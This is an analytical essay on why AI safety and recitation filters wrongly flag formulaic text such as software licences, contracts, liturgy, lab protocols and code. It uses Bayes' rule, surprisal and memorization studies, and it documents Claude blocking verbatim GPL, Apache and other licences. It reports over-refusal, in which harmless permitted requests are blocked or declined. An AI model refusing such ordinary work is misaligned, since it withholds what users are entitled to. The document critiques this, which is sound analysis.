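# False Positives of Safety Filters in Formulaic Genres: Law, Code, Liturgy, Laboratory Protocols and Traditional Music

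## What do safety filters check, and what makes a genre formulaic?

A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to add the GNU General Public License (GPL), a standard open-source licence, to a project. The answer broke off with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", as mccoyb reported in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*.

A safety filter is software that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI model or online platform and acts when it finds something the operator does not want. Operators use filters to avoid reproducing other people's work and to avoid helping anyone do harm. Both kinds of filter produce false positives, or false alarms, which are harmless items that the filter flags. In a formulaic genre, convention fixes much of the wording, structure or melody, so works made independently resemble each other, which makes false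 positives more likely. Examples include licences and contracts, computer code, scripture and liturgy, laboratory protocols, and traditional tunes. The GPL, a software licence, is an extreme case because its text is supposed to be the same in every project that adopts it.

Filters are either similarity-based or content-based. A similarity-based filter acts when an output or upload matches an item in a reference collection closely enough. A content-based filter judges a text by its words, topic or apparent purpose, without comparing it with any particular source. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, the technical reference for its AI models' responses, distinguishes the two types in its list of reasons for a model stopping early: RECITATION if the text may come from an existing source, SAFETY if it may break a safety policy, and BLOCKLIST if it contains a term from a list set up by the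 customer.

Other products are less clear about it. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that this error generally comes from efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing material and implies no judgement about the propriety of the content, though the words "content filtering policy" suggest otherwise. So the GPL probably triggered a recitation filter, a similarity-based filter that stops a language model from repeating existing text or code, but the error message alone does not confirm this.

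### How a similarity-based filter works

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*. They first cut every text in the protected collection into overlapping strings of 25 characters and index the strings in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether a string belongs to a stored set. A Bloom filter never misses a string that is in the set, but it occasionally reports one that is not.

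After the language model writes an answer, the system standardizes spacing, punctuation and capitals, slides a 25-character window along the text one character at a time, and looks up each string. It then merges neighbouring hits, so *k* hits in a row make a matched passage of 25 + *k* − 1 characters, and 76 hits make a passage of 100 characters. The filter acts if the longest passage exceeds a set length, called the threshold. A second model then receives the answer and the offending passages and rewrites the answer, and the check runs again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the system can return a refusal.

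The researchers tried this on news articles, using a model deliberately trained on those articles. About a fifth of its raw answers contained a verbatim quotation of more than 100 characters, and rewriting removed nearly all of these. With a limit of 50 characters, 10.9% of the answers on a set of *New York Times* articles still contained a longer quotation after rewriting, and only refusals brought the figure to zero.

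Long names appeared in a notably high share of the quotations that survived. Zhang and colleagues cite "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which they count as 62 characters. They consider such overprotection a minor problem in practice, because the filtered answers conveyed the facts in the articles almost as well as the unfiltered ones. That is reasonable for news, where a writer can reword most sentences, but nobody can reword the name of a church or the text of a licence.

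Filters differ in what text they compare and when they check it. *MemFree*, a method from *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), checks each token (a word or part of one) before the model adds it. If the token would complete a sequence stored from the training data, the model has to pick another. The paper acknowledges that this also blocks common phrases of ten or more tokens, but judges the harm to be low, based on a qualitative impression. According to GitHub, its coding assistant Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with an index of every public repository on the site, which is refreshed every few months.

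Thresholds also differ within a single product. Microsoft's protected text detector flags more than 200 characters taken verbatim from a news article, or more than 11 words from a song lyric. For recipes, the limit is 40 characters of anecdote or creative description, while ingredient lists and basic cooking instructions are allowed. The recipe rule separates what the cook invented from what any competent cook would have to write. Most similarity-based filters do not make this distinction when they measure a match.

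### How a content-based filter works

The crudest content-based filter is a list of forbidden words. Most current ones are classifiers, which are models that developers train on examples of harmful and harmless text to score new text. Google Cloud, for example, rates the probability of harm in each category from negligible to high, and rates severity separately. A hazard classifier screens requests or answers for dangerous subject matter such as weapons or cyberattacks. A guard model is a general-purpose classifier, separate from the main model, that labels text safe or unsafe under a policy.

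A filter's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers chose thresholds for two hazard classifiers, one for what users typed and one for what the model wrote. They tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) while keeping false alarms under preset limits on several collections of test queries. For single questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the limit was 5%.

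Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to the main model's internal activity. The second stage uses a stronger combination of classifiers that evaluates the request and the answer together.

The main model may also decline a request by itself because it was trained to. Users can't easily tell this from a classifier's intervention, and the term over-refusal covers both when the request is harmless. A mistaken danger score from a content-based filter is harder to dispute than a wrong match. Someone can look up the source of a match and compare it, but a score of "high" gives an honest user very little to argue with. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the "cyber" category.

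### What may follow a flag

When a filter blocks a response, an error replaces the output. According to Anthropic, Claude Code re-sends the request once if the filter stops the response early enough, and shows the error if the second response fails too. In a refusal, the user gets a reply that declines the task. A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This happens with some requests to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic promises in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* to notify the user of the switch.

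Some systems let the output through with a citation. If a customer permits matching suggestions, Copilot lists the repositories that contain the same code and the licences that apply to it. Microsoft lets developers block matched code, annotate it or turn the filter off. A flag can also lead to action against the user. Anthropic may warn users who try to extract copyrighted content, and may suspend or close their accounts if they persist.

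The harm from a false positive depends heavily on what the system does next. An unnecessary citation takes a developer only a glance to check and may even be useful, whereas a block withholds the whole answer.

### How to count the mistakes

Imagine 1,000 requests, of which 20 are truly harmful, and a filter that sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented. For a similarity-based filter, read "copied" for "harmful".)

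| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful (in this example, 20 of 1,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (18 of 67, or 27%).

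So a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate is wrong nearly three times out of four when it raises an alarm. There is no trick in this. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, and 5% of a large number exceeds 90% of a small one. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of just under 2%, even though its error rates on harmful and harmless requests would not have changed.

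Youden's J is recall minus the false positive rate. Here J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A perfect filter would have a J of 1. A filter that flagged 30% of texts at random would have 30% recall and a 30% false positive rate, so its J would be 0.

J ignores the base rate, so it is useful for comparing filters but a poor guide to how users experience them. If the operator raises the threshold so that the filter flags 14 of the harmful requests and 7 of the harmless ones, precision rises from 27% to 67%, and the filter flags far fewer honest users. But J falls from 0.85 to 0.69, because the filter now misses 6 harmful requests instead of 2. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm the missed requests could do, which neither precision nor J measures.

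The false positive rate can also be low on average but high for one kind of request. Suppose 40 of the 980 harmless requests ask for standard legal texts, and 36 of the original 49 false alarms fall on them. The false positive rate is still 5% overall, but it is 90% for requests for legal texts and 1.4% for all others.

Copilot's matches with public code are uneven in this way, though a match is not necessarily a false positive. In 2023 GitHub reported that fewer than 1% of suggestions matched public code. Matches almost never occurred inside an existing application, but were far more common in empty or nearly empty files, where the assistant has little context. The matching code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of repositories, which suggests it was common property rather than stolen.

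### What makes a genre formulaic

The most careful account of formulaic language comes from the study of Homer. Scholars had long noted the repetitions and stock epithets in the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey*, but these terms were vague. The American classicist Milman Parry instead defined a formula as a set of words that poets regularly use for one "essential idea" wherever the metre makes the same demands. His collaborator Albert Lord adopted this definition in *The Formula*, a chapter of *The Singer of Tales*.

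To be a formula, a repeated phrase must also fit a particular kind of slot and do a particular job there. The course page *ORAL FORMULAS* counts some 25,000 repeated phrases in 28,000 lines and describes a "rule of economy", under which the tradition generally offers only one formula for a given idea at a given place in the line. Two singers from the same tradition who need the same idea at the same place will then produce the same words without copying each other.

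Lord adds a looser category in the book's *Introduction*, the formulaic expression, which is a line or half line built on the pattern of existing formulas. Its wording can be new even though its pattern is familiar. Exact formulas trigger a filter that looks for verbatim matches, while formulaic expressions are more likely to trigger one that accepts near matches, or a classifier that has learnt what a dangerous text usually looks like.

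In law, formulas are called boilerplate, which the legal publisher Nolo's dictionary defines as the routine and often preprinted standard provisions of a contract, form or pleading. LexisNexis' *Boilerplate clauses* says they deal with the mechanics of an agreement and with legal points that arise in most transactions. This nearly matches Parry's definition of a formula, with a place in the contract instead of the metre. The match is imperfect, and formulaic works need not be identical. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, notes that even the most standard clauses vary to a surprising degree between drafters and across industries.

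Each of the five genres follows convention for its own reason. In law, the reason is certainty. According to Wikipedia's *Boilerplate clause*, parties use standard clauses so that they know where they stand if they later dispute the terms. A drafter who rewrites a familiar clause for the sake of originality gives the other side something to litigate. IP Glossary adds that boilerplate saves drafting effort and serves as a checklist of what an agreement should contain.

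Code must interoperate, so a program that calls another must use the names and argument order that the other one defines. A programmer who follows the usual idioms also writes code that colleagues can read. Some exercises have so few sensible solutions that everyone's code looks alike. GitHub tells users to verify that Copilot's matching works by prompting for "commonly used code", and gives FizzBuzz, a beginners' counting exercise, as the example.

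Liturgy and scripture depend on exact wording. A congregation can only pray aloud together if everyone has the same words, and where a rite prescribes a text, a paraphrase may not count as performing the rite. A second laboratory can repeat an experiment only if the first has stated quantities, temperatures and the order of steps in terms that both understand. Laboratory protocols therefore resemble each other more in vocabulary and layout than in whole sentences, so classifiers are more likely to flag them wrongly than filters that match text.

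Players of traditional music learn tunes from one another by ear, and recurring phrases and regular forms make it possible to remember them. Lord describes something similar in sung epic, where singers who could not write built their songs from formulas and themes, using a method that had evolved over many generations.

In all five genres, likeness to earlier work is a sign of competence. It shows that the lawyer knows the settled wording or that the technician has followed the method. Originality lies in the choice and arrangement of familiar parts. According to a description quoted in *Epic formula*, a fine *guslar*, or South Slavic singer of epics, handles his clichés "as we play with cards", ordering them differently to suit his purpose.

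## Why does resemblance stop being evidence when convention produces it?

A filter that compares texts can show only that two passages are alike. To conclude that one writer copied the other, we also have to assume that people working separately would rarely choose the same words. That assumption is safe for short stories but fails for the clause that names the law governing a contract, because another careful lawyer working independently would very likely write the same thing.

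### What a match adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on this assumption. Write P(match | copied) for the probability that the filter finds a match given that the text is a copy, and P(match | independent) for the same probability given that the writer never used the stored work. Then

odds of copying after a match = odds of copying before × P(match | copied) / P(match | independent).

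The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is all that the match contributes to the odds. A ratio of 950 turns a remote suspicion into a strong one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 texts, 1% are copies. The filter catches 95% of them, producing 950 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how many of the 99,000 independent texts also match something.

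| Chance that an independent text matches | Likelihood ratio | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 950 | 950 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 95 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 950 | 19,800 | 5% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 950 | 94,050 | 1% |

Only convention changes from row to row; the filter catches the same share of copies in each, and copies are equally common. In the last row, independent texts match as often as copies do, so precision falls to the base rate and the operator would do as well by picking texts at random.

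Catching more copies barely improves precision. If the filter in the third row caught every copy instead of 95% of them, precision would rise from 4.6% to 4.8%. A higher base rate helps much more, and where a fifth of the texts are copies, the same filter reaches a precision of 54%. A match can therefore be useful evidence when there are separate grounds for suspicion, even though it means little in a routine scan of everyone's work, which is what operators of recitation filters mostly do.

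A product that applies one threshold to every genre can sit in the top row for fiction and in the third row for contracts.

### Why the length of a match is a poor measure

Most similarity-based filters try to keep accidental matches rare by requiring matches to be long. A long match is unlikely to be accidental when each additional word is hard to guess. In formulaic text most words are easy to guess, so even a long match may be accidental.

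Information theory offers a direct measure. The surprisal of a word is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability given the words before it, and the surprisal of a passage is the sum over its words:

S = −log₂ P(w₁) − log₂ P(w₂ | w₁) − … − log₂ P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

A word that was one of two equally likely choices carries 1 bit of information, a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10, and a word that was certain to come next carries none. Bits add when probabilities multiply, so if the words in a passage carry S bits in total, the chance that an independent writer produces exactly that passage is 2 to the power of −S.

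Compare two passages:

- This Agreement shall be governed by and construed in accordance with the laws of
- My cousin kept the ferry timetable in a biscuit tin beneath her broken accordion

Both have 14 words and, counting spaces, 80 characters. A filter that measures length cannot tell them apart.

Suppose a drafter has just typed the heading "Governing Law". (The probabilities here are invented but not outlandish.) The drafter has a real choice at four words, and we can give each option a probability of 0.5: "This" or "The", "shall" or "will", "and" or a direct jump to "the laws", "laws" or "law". The other ten words are almost automatic, with a probability of 0.9 each. Together, the fourteen words carry about 5.5 bits of information, so roughly one drafter in 46 would write exactly these words without having seen the stored contract.

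If each of the eight least predictable words in the sentence about the cousin's timetable has a probability of 1 in 4,096, and each of the other six has a probability of 1 in 8, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴, or 114 bits. Even if a billion people each wrote a thousand sentences, we wouldn't expect a repeat, so a match is overwhelming evidence of copying. With the earlier 1% base rate and 95% detection rate, a match on the clause raises the probability of copying to only about 31%.

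A longer match with the clause adds little evidence. Another fourteen words, each with a probability of 0.9, would double the match's length but add only about 2 bits. A drafter who has begun the standard clause will usually finish it, so a filter that treats each further word as fresh evidence counts the same fact repeatedly.

The figures above are for one stored passage, and an honest writer is more likely to match something by accident when the filter stores millions. As a rough rule, each doubling of the collection requires up to one more bit of surprisal to keep accidental matches equally rare.

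Surprisal depends on the model used to calculate the probabilities. A model of general English would rate a phrase from a creed as surprising, though everyone in the congregation knows it by heart. A language model that has memorized a novel makes the opposite error and rates the novel's sentences as predictable. The right baseline is a model trained on the genre but not on the particular work, which is not always easy to obtain.

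Researchers who study memorization in language models have reached a similar view. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) holds that a claim of memorization is valid only relative to "a baseline of general predictability", and that a short verbatim match cannot support such a claim by itself. The paper also argues against attributing all reproduction of training text to luck, because some text comes out many orders of magnitude more often than the baseline would allow. Resemblance can therefore be excellent evidence, provided someone has worked out how much to expect without copying.

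### The same problem in classifiers

A high score from a content-based filter is evidence of harm only to the extent that harmful texts get high scores more often than harmless ones do.

Everyday harmless requests cluster at low scores and harmful ones at high scores, with a wide gap between them. The operator sets the threshold in that gap, so nearly every request falls on the correct side.

Harmless laboratory protocols name the same organisms, reagents and temperatures as dangerous ones, in the same imperative sentences and numbered steps. If the classifier has learnt to react to these features, it gives harmless protocols high scores too, and many of these overlap with the scores of harmful protocols. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the filter will then flag some harmless protocols, miss some harmful ones, or both.

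In an invented example, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 20 for everyday requests, 70 for harmless protocols and 80 for harmful requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless protocols flagged | Everyday requests flagged | Youden's J on protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 93% | 69% | almost none | 0.24 |
| 75 | 69% | 31% | almost none | 0.38 |
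| 85 | 31% | 7% | almost none | 0.24 |

The threshold of 75, halfway between the two right-hand centres, gives the highest J, but even that is poor. Moving the threshold reduces either missed harm or false alarms while increasing the other, and doesn't make the classifier any better at telling protocols apart. A developer who tested this filter only on everyday requests would see a false positive rate of almost zero at all three thresholds.

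The example reflects a general limit on J, which cannot exceed the total variation distance between harmful and harmless texts on the features a classifier uses. To find this distance, one compares the share of harmful texts with the share of harmless texts that have each combination of features the classifier might respond to, and takes the largest difference. If harmful and harmless texts in a genre show the same surface features equally often, the distance is zero. Recall then equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and more training on the same features cannot improve it.

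Only testing can show how far this limit applies to real classifiers, because they may pick up more than vocabulary and layout. A classifier may confuse harmless texts with harmful ones because it has learnt a shortcut, such as treating the name of a pathogen as a sign of bad intent. Developers can reduce this confusion by training it on harmless texts that contain the name. But the texts themselves can also overlap. If a student and an attacker send the same request word for word, a classifier could tell them apart only with outside information, such as who is asking.

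### How much works resemble each other without copying

Researchers can measure how often independent works match, and they did so early and on a large scale for computer code. In *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, Gabel and Su (2010) gathered 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 open-source projects and asked how much of each project a programmer could have assembled by pasting in pieces of the others.

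They treated each program as a string of tokens (names, operators, brackets and so on) and cut it into overlapping sequences of a fixed length. A token counted as redundant if at least one sequence containing it also occurred elsewhere in the collection. To measure accidental likeness, they left out duplicate files, files with the same name and the standard opening lines that load other code. They compared the code once as written and once with the programmer's own names replaced by placeholders.

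| Length of sequence | Redundant, exact match | Redundant, names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about one line) | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 0–2% | 2–5% |

The figures are medians across projects, and the ranges cover the three languages. A single line of code is rarely unique if we ignore names. At 20 tokens, or about three lines, the columns differ widely, which Gabel and Su take as a sign of incidental similarity, in which programmers arrive at the same structure and fill in their own names. By 77 tokens the columns are nearly equal, and most of the remaining similarity is probably deliberate copying. They call this interpretation only probable, because two people can write identical code by chance and a copyist can rename everything.

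How long a match must be to count as evidence depends on how the filter compares code. A filter that ignores names needs a much longer match than one that requires exact text. The percentages are also probably too low for current use, since Copilot's index of public code offers many more chances of an accidental match.

The most useful study for prose, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024), includes a human baseline. It tested the leading chatbots of the time on 3,696 ordinary prompts, such as requests for stories, tutorials and reviews, and searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to their answers. Its main measure was the share of each answer that fell within a string of at least 50 characters also found online. This share averaged about 7% for Google's Gemini models and over 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

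They ran the same search on writing posted after the models' training data ended, using short stories and explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. The median was zero in all three groups, so a 50-character match is unusual in honest human writing of these kinds. But none of them is a formulaic genre, so the result doesn't show what the search would find in contracts or prayers.

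The overlap between the models' writing and text on the web varied a good deal with convention. Expository writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about events before and after the end of their training, and found almost twice as much overlap for the earlier events. The models could not have memorized reports of the later events, so a little over half of the overlap on the earlier ones is roughly what we should expect from the conventions of news writing, along with some text remembered from older articles.

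Some of the 50-character matches were distinctive enough to appear on only a handful of web pages, while others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The matched strings had a median perplexity of 281.9, against 369.6 for strings of the same length that did not match. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, so these medians correspond to 8.1 and 8.5 bits per token. Matched text was therefore slightly more predictable, as the argument from convention requires, but Aerni and colleagues concede that the line between common idiom and problematic copying is "fuzzy and subjective". Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of answers containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000.

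Those models are now out of date. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested three open models and found long matches in about 1–2% of their answers, counting a full match of at least 20 tokens or a matching span of at least 50. Only 2–3% of prompts produced any matches, but those prompts did so in four to seven of their ten answers on average. Users who need that kind of text will therefore trigger a recitation filter repeatedly, while most others never will.

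### What language models recite

A language model can match existing text because it stored the text or because the text was predictable, and early measurements did not distinguish the two. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, tried to separate them. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, and collected every case in which a model was given 32 tokens from its training data and produced exactly the next 32.

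"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" sorts the passages that language models memorized into recitation, where the training data contained the continuation at least six times; reconstruction, where the passage followed a simple repeating or counting pattern; and recollection, which covered everything else. Most cases were recitation. The recited prose was largely web page boilerplate, liturgy, software licences and other legalese, and the recited code was largely web development boilerplate. Nearly all of these are formulaic genres, though the study was about memorization rather than convention. Reconstruction raises a different problem for filters, because a model can complete such a pattern perfectly without ever having seen the passage.

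Legal and liturgical passages were common even in recollection, the category for rarely seen text. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that the models were learning slight variants of familiar texts, such as another translation of a prayer or a different section number in a statute.

The classification has not held up well. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small neural networks to recognize the categories from the models' attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. If the categories reflected different processes inside the models, the networks should have been able to tell them apart. The networks' lowest F₁ score (a combination of precision and recall) for any category was 64.7%.

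A simpler scheme did much better, with a worst score of 89.0%. It distinguishes text that the model did not reproduce, text that it guessed because the opening largely determined the rest, and text that it recalled. Dentan and colleagues report that the model guessed a significant proportion of the text it reproduced. They also found no meaningful difference in attention between a random string and a software licence that the model had seen 50 or 1,000 times. Their evidence comes from Pythia alone, so it may not carry over to larger and newer models. If it does, models sometimes produce an exact match of 32 tokens by predicting the text rather than recalling it.

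*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of such matches. Those reproduced perfectly include a run of numbered variable names, a series of consecutive dates and a verse from the Acts of the Apostles. The model also completed a copyright line, labelled as part of a common licence, with 97% accuracy.

The cleanest way to subtract predictability is to use a second model as a reference. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counts a function as memorized only if the model under study reproduces it nearly verbatim and the reference model does not. The reference model also reproduced many functions, either because its own training data contained near-identical code or because the code was boilerplate predictable from the context. Excluding these left 0.5% of functions. In Bayes' rule, the reference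 model's match rate estimates P(match | independent), though imperfectly if that model's training data included the same code.

### Contracts and methods sections

Contracts are less uniform than people tend to assume, at least as whole documents. Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, compared 12,407 agreements filed with the US securities regulator between 1994 and 2014, some 77 million pairs. They measured similarity by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. In a random sample of pairs, the median similarity was 19.9%, and only 0.5% exceeded 30%. But an agreement and the earlier one used as its template most often shared about half their text.

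Similarity between entire merger agreements is good evidence that one descends from the other, but filters act on passages, and individual clauses resemble each other much more than whole agreements do. *Investigating Strategies for Clause Recommendation* (Joshi, Balaji and colleagues, 2023) bases its method for proposing contract wording on the "considerable similarity" among clauses of the same type. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes share purchase agreements as often consisting of very similar blocks of text with different parameters, such as the price. It cites a 2016 estimate that about half of the text of the provisions in international acquisitions changes little or not at all.

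Near matches will be more common than exact ones, because copied clauses change as lawyers reuse them. In *Boiling Down Boilerplate in M&A Agreements*, Anderson and Manns (2019) traced boilerplate provisions that came from a common source and found that their wording diverged along separate chains of copying.

Official documents show the same repetition. For *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025), researchers grouped government decisions by similarity, checked the document at the centre of each group by hand, and found that the vast majority of these documents came from templates. Because the check covered only these typical documents, it does not show what proportion of all decisions rely on boilerplate.

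For laboratory work, the nearest evidence comes from published papers. In *Text recycling in STEM*, Anson and Moskovitz (2020) looked for wording that researchers had reused from their own earlier papers. They took five papers from each of 80 US government-funded research projects and compared them sentence by sentence within each project. On average, they found about three recycled sentences per paper, out of around 250.

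Anson and Moskovitz's program had a precision of about 93% after they tuned it on examples that people had sorted by hand. It still flagged a statement that all procedures followed the official guide for the care of laboratory animals, which some institutions encourage their researchers to repeat word for word. It also flagged two sentences that listed different chemicals from the same supplier. Anson and Moskovitz consider such errors "nearly unavoidable computationally" because both kinds of wording are so frequent in scientific writing.

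They also describe an early study by Miguel Roig, who in 2005 compared nine psychology articles with their authors' previous work by searching for shared strings of six words. Five pairs of papers had a substantial number of them, nearly all in the methods sections. The sample is tiny, but overlap is to be expected there because researchers often describe the same apparatus and steps again. Both studies compared papers from the same authors or teams, so neither measures how often two unrelated laboratories produce the same sentence, which is the baseline a filter would need for protocols.

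### Copied, but not wrongly

One objection is that formulaic text often is copied. Deal lawyers draft "almost universally" from templates (Badawi, de Fontenay and Nyarko, 2023, *The Value of M&A Drafting*), and developers who release code under the GPL copy the licence text. If so, a filter that reports copying in these genres is usually correct, and it is irrelevant that independent authors can produce matching text.

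"Copied" needs a more exact definition because it can mean two things. Copying is causal if the later text would have been different without the earlier one. Wrongful copying is causal copying to which someone has a legitimate objection, for instance because the copyist had no permission or passed the work off as original. A match between two texts is evidence of causal copying, but it is evidence of wrongful copying only if copying in that genre is usually wrongful.

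In a hypothetical set of 10,000 contracts, lawyers adapted 8,000 from templates they were free to use and wrote 1,900 without a template. The other 100 are wrongful copies. The template-based contracts and the wrongful copies both match a stored contract 95% of the time, while the contracts written without a template match 20% of the time.

| | Contracts | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted copies | 8,000 | 7,600 |
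| Independent drafts | 1,900 | 380 |
| Wrongful copies | 100 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,075 |

Given a match, the probability of causal copying is 95%, but the probability of wrongful copying is only 1.2%, up from 1% before the match. An operator who treats a match as an offence will therefore nearly always be wrong.

Weighting matches by surprisal, so that rarer wording counts for more, would make a filter better at detecting that one text was copied from another, but not at judging whether the copying was wrongful. That depends on ownership, permission and custom, which are not in the wording. Anderson and Manns found that lawyers sometimes leave details of an old deal in a new agreement by mistake. Such a detail is highly improbable in an independent draft, so it is strong evidence that the lawyer used the old agreement as a template, but doing so was ordinary practice.

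Unlike in formulaic genres, a long match in a film review is very good evidence of plagiarism, because reviewers have no shared template and are supposed to give their own opinion. In the study by Aerni and colleagues, the median human review had no overlap with the web, but the average was above 7%. When the researchers examined the 135 reviews that overlapped by at least 80%, they found that 101 contained verbatim copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 were copies from other websites.

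Text recycling lies between these cases. Everyone agrees that the words come from the earlier paper, but the rules on reusing them conflict. Dozens of journals have published editorials on recycling, many of which condemn it outright, while the American Psychological Association and the Committee on Publication Ethics accept it in some contexts. Anson and Moskovitz found that researchers altered recycled sentences more often than they repeated them verbatim, sometimes apparently only to disguise the reuse. A filter that looks for exact matches would catch only the undisguised reuse.

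A language model that writes out the GPL is almost certainly copying it from its training data, where the licence appears many times. A recitation filter that blocks the output has correctly identified the source, but the block is still a false positive in the sense that matters to the developer, because the copying harms no one.

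## Why are licences, contracts and court documents blocked?

The filter that blocked mccoyb's licence is meant to keep Claude from repeating existing material, so it was probably working as intended. Anthropic acknowledges that some users see the error when they aren't "intending for Claude to replicate or regurgitate anything". But a developer who adds a licence to a project does want an exact copy, and the GPL's opening lines allow everyone to copy its text verbatim but not to change it.

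### Which licences Claude withholds

In September 2025, mccoyb's copy of Claude Code tried to download the GPL from the GNU project's website. The server returned an error, so Claude Code began writing the licence from memory, and the filter blocked the output. When mccoyb pasted the whole licence into the prompt, Claude Code created the file.

Later reports concern the AGPL, a variant of the GPL whose obligations also cover software offered over a network. In January 2026, mickdarling's *Claude Code Unable to generate a AGPLv3 license* reported the problem on several projects. In *Tell HN* that May, freedomben described four blocks across three projects and began to suspect "an intentional decision" by Anthropic.

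In the thread *How to turn this off?*, a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported that the blocks came when Claude was writing out something it would have made more sense to copy from a file. One example was an 11.1 KB LICENSE.txt. The user did not name the licence, but Apache 2.0 is about that size. Cursor's staff confirmed that the error came from Anthropic and that Cursor could not switch the filter off.

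The most systematic evidence is a test that a Reddit user ran in June 2026. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, an automated news report, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the verbatim text of 13 licences and posted 12 links to the resulting conversations. Claude delivered five and withheld eight. Copyleft licences require people who distribute modified versions to pass on the same terms, while permissive licences do not. Lengths in the table are rounded.

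| Licence | Type | Length in characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTFPL | Permissive | 500 | Delivered |
| MIT | Permissive | 1,100 | Delivered |
| Unlicense | Public-domain dedication | 1,200 | Delivered |
| BSD-2 | Permissive | 1,300 | Delivered |
| BSD-3 | Permissive | 1,500 | Delivered |
| Apache 2.0 | Permissive | 11,000 | Withheld |
| EPL-2.0 | Weak copyleft | 14,000 | Withheld |
| MPL-2.0 | Weak copyleft | 17,000 | Withheld |
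| LGPL-2.1 | Weak copyleft | 26,000 | Withheld |
| SSPL | Strong copyleft terms | 30,000 | Withheld |
| AGPL-3 | Copyleft | 34,000 | Withheld |
| GPL-3 | Copyleft | 35,000 | Withheld |
| "BSL" | Unclear | Unclear | Withheld |

The user read the result as hostility to copyleft. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* preserves the title and first lines of the original post, which suggested that Anthropic may be blocking licences that keep code out of commercial use. But the user had been trying to apply the AGPL, which allows commercial use as long as the source code is shared.

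Apache 2.0 is a bigger problem for this reading. Youssuff Quips (2026) lists it with MIT and BSD among the permissive licences, which allow others to build closed-source products on the code. If Anthropic wanted to keep copyleft out of its customers' projects, it would have no reason to withhold Apache. The gentic.news report points to Apache's patent clause and suggests that Anthropic might bind itself by printing a licence, but a licence takes effect only when a rights holder applies it to a work.

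The MIT licence came through, which counts against another explanation, suggested by a commenter on mccoyb's post, that Anthropic wants to stop Claude from accidentally relicensing a customer's product. The danger is real, and another commenter had seen Claude Code try to put an MIT licence on proprietary code, but a filter meant to prevent this should block MIT first.

Length explains the results better. Leaving "BSL" aside, every licence under about 1,500 characters came through and every one over about 11,000 was blocked, so a length threshold anywhere between the two would produce this result. "BSL" often means the Business Source License, which restricts commercial use and runs to several thousand characters, but in GitHub's *Choosing the right license* "BSL-1.0" stands for the Boost licence, which is permissive and about as short as BSD-2. If the user tested Boost, length cannot be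 the whole explanation.

Copyleft licences also tend to be long because they have more conditions to spell out, so a test of 13 popular licences can hardly separate the two explanations. A better test would add short copyleft licences, such as the Sleepycat License, and more long permissive ones, such as the Academic Free License. It would also repeat each request several times and cut the GPL into pieces to see at what length blocking starts.

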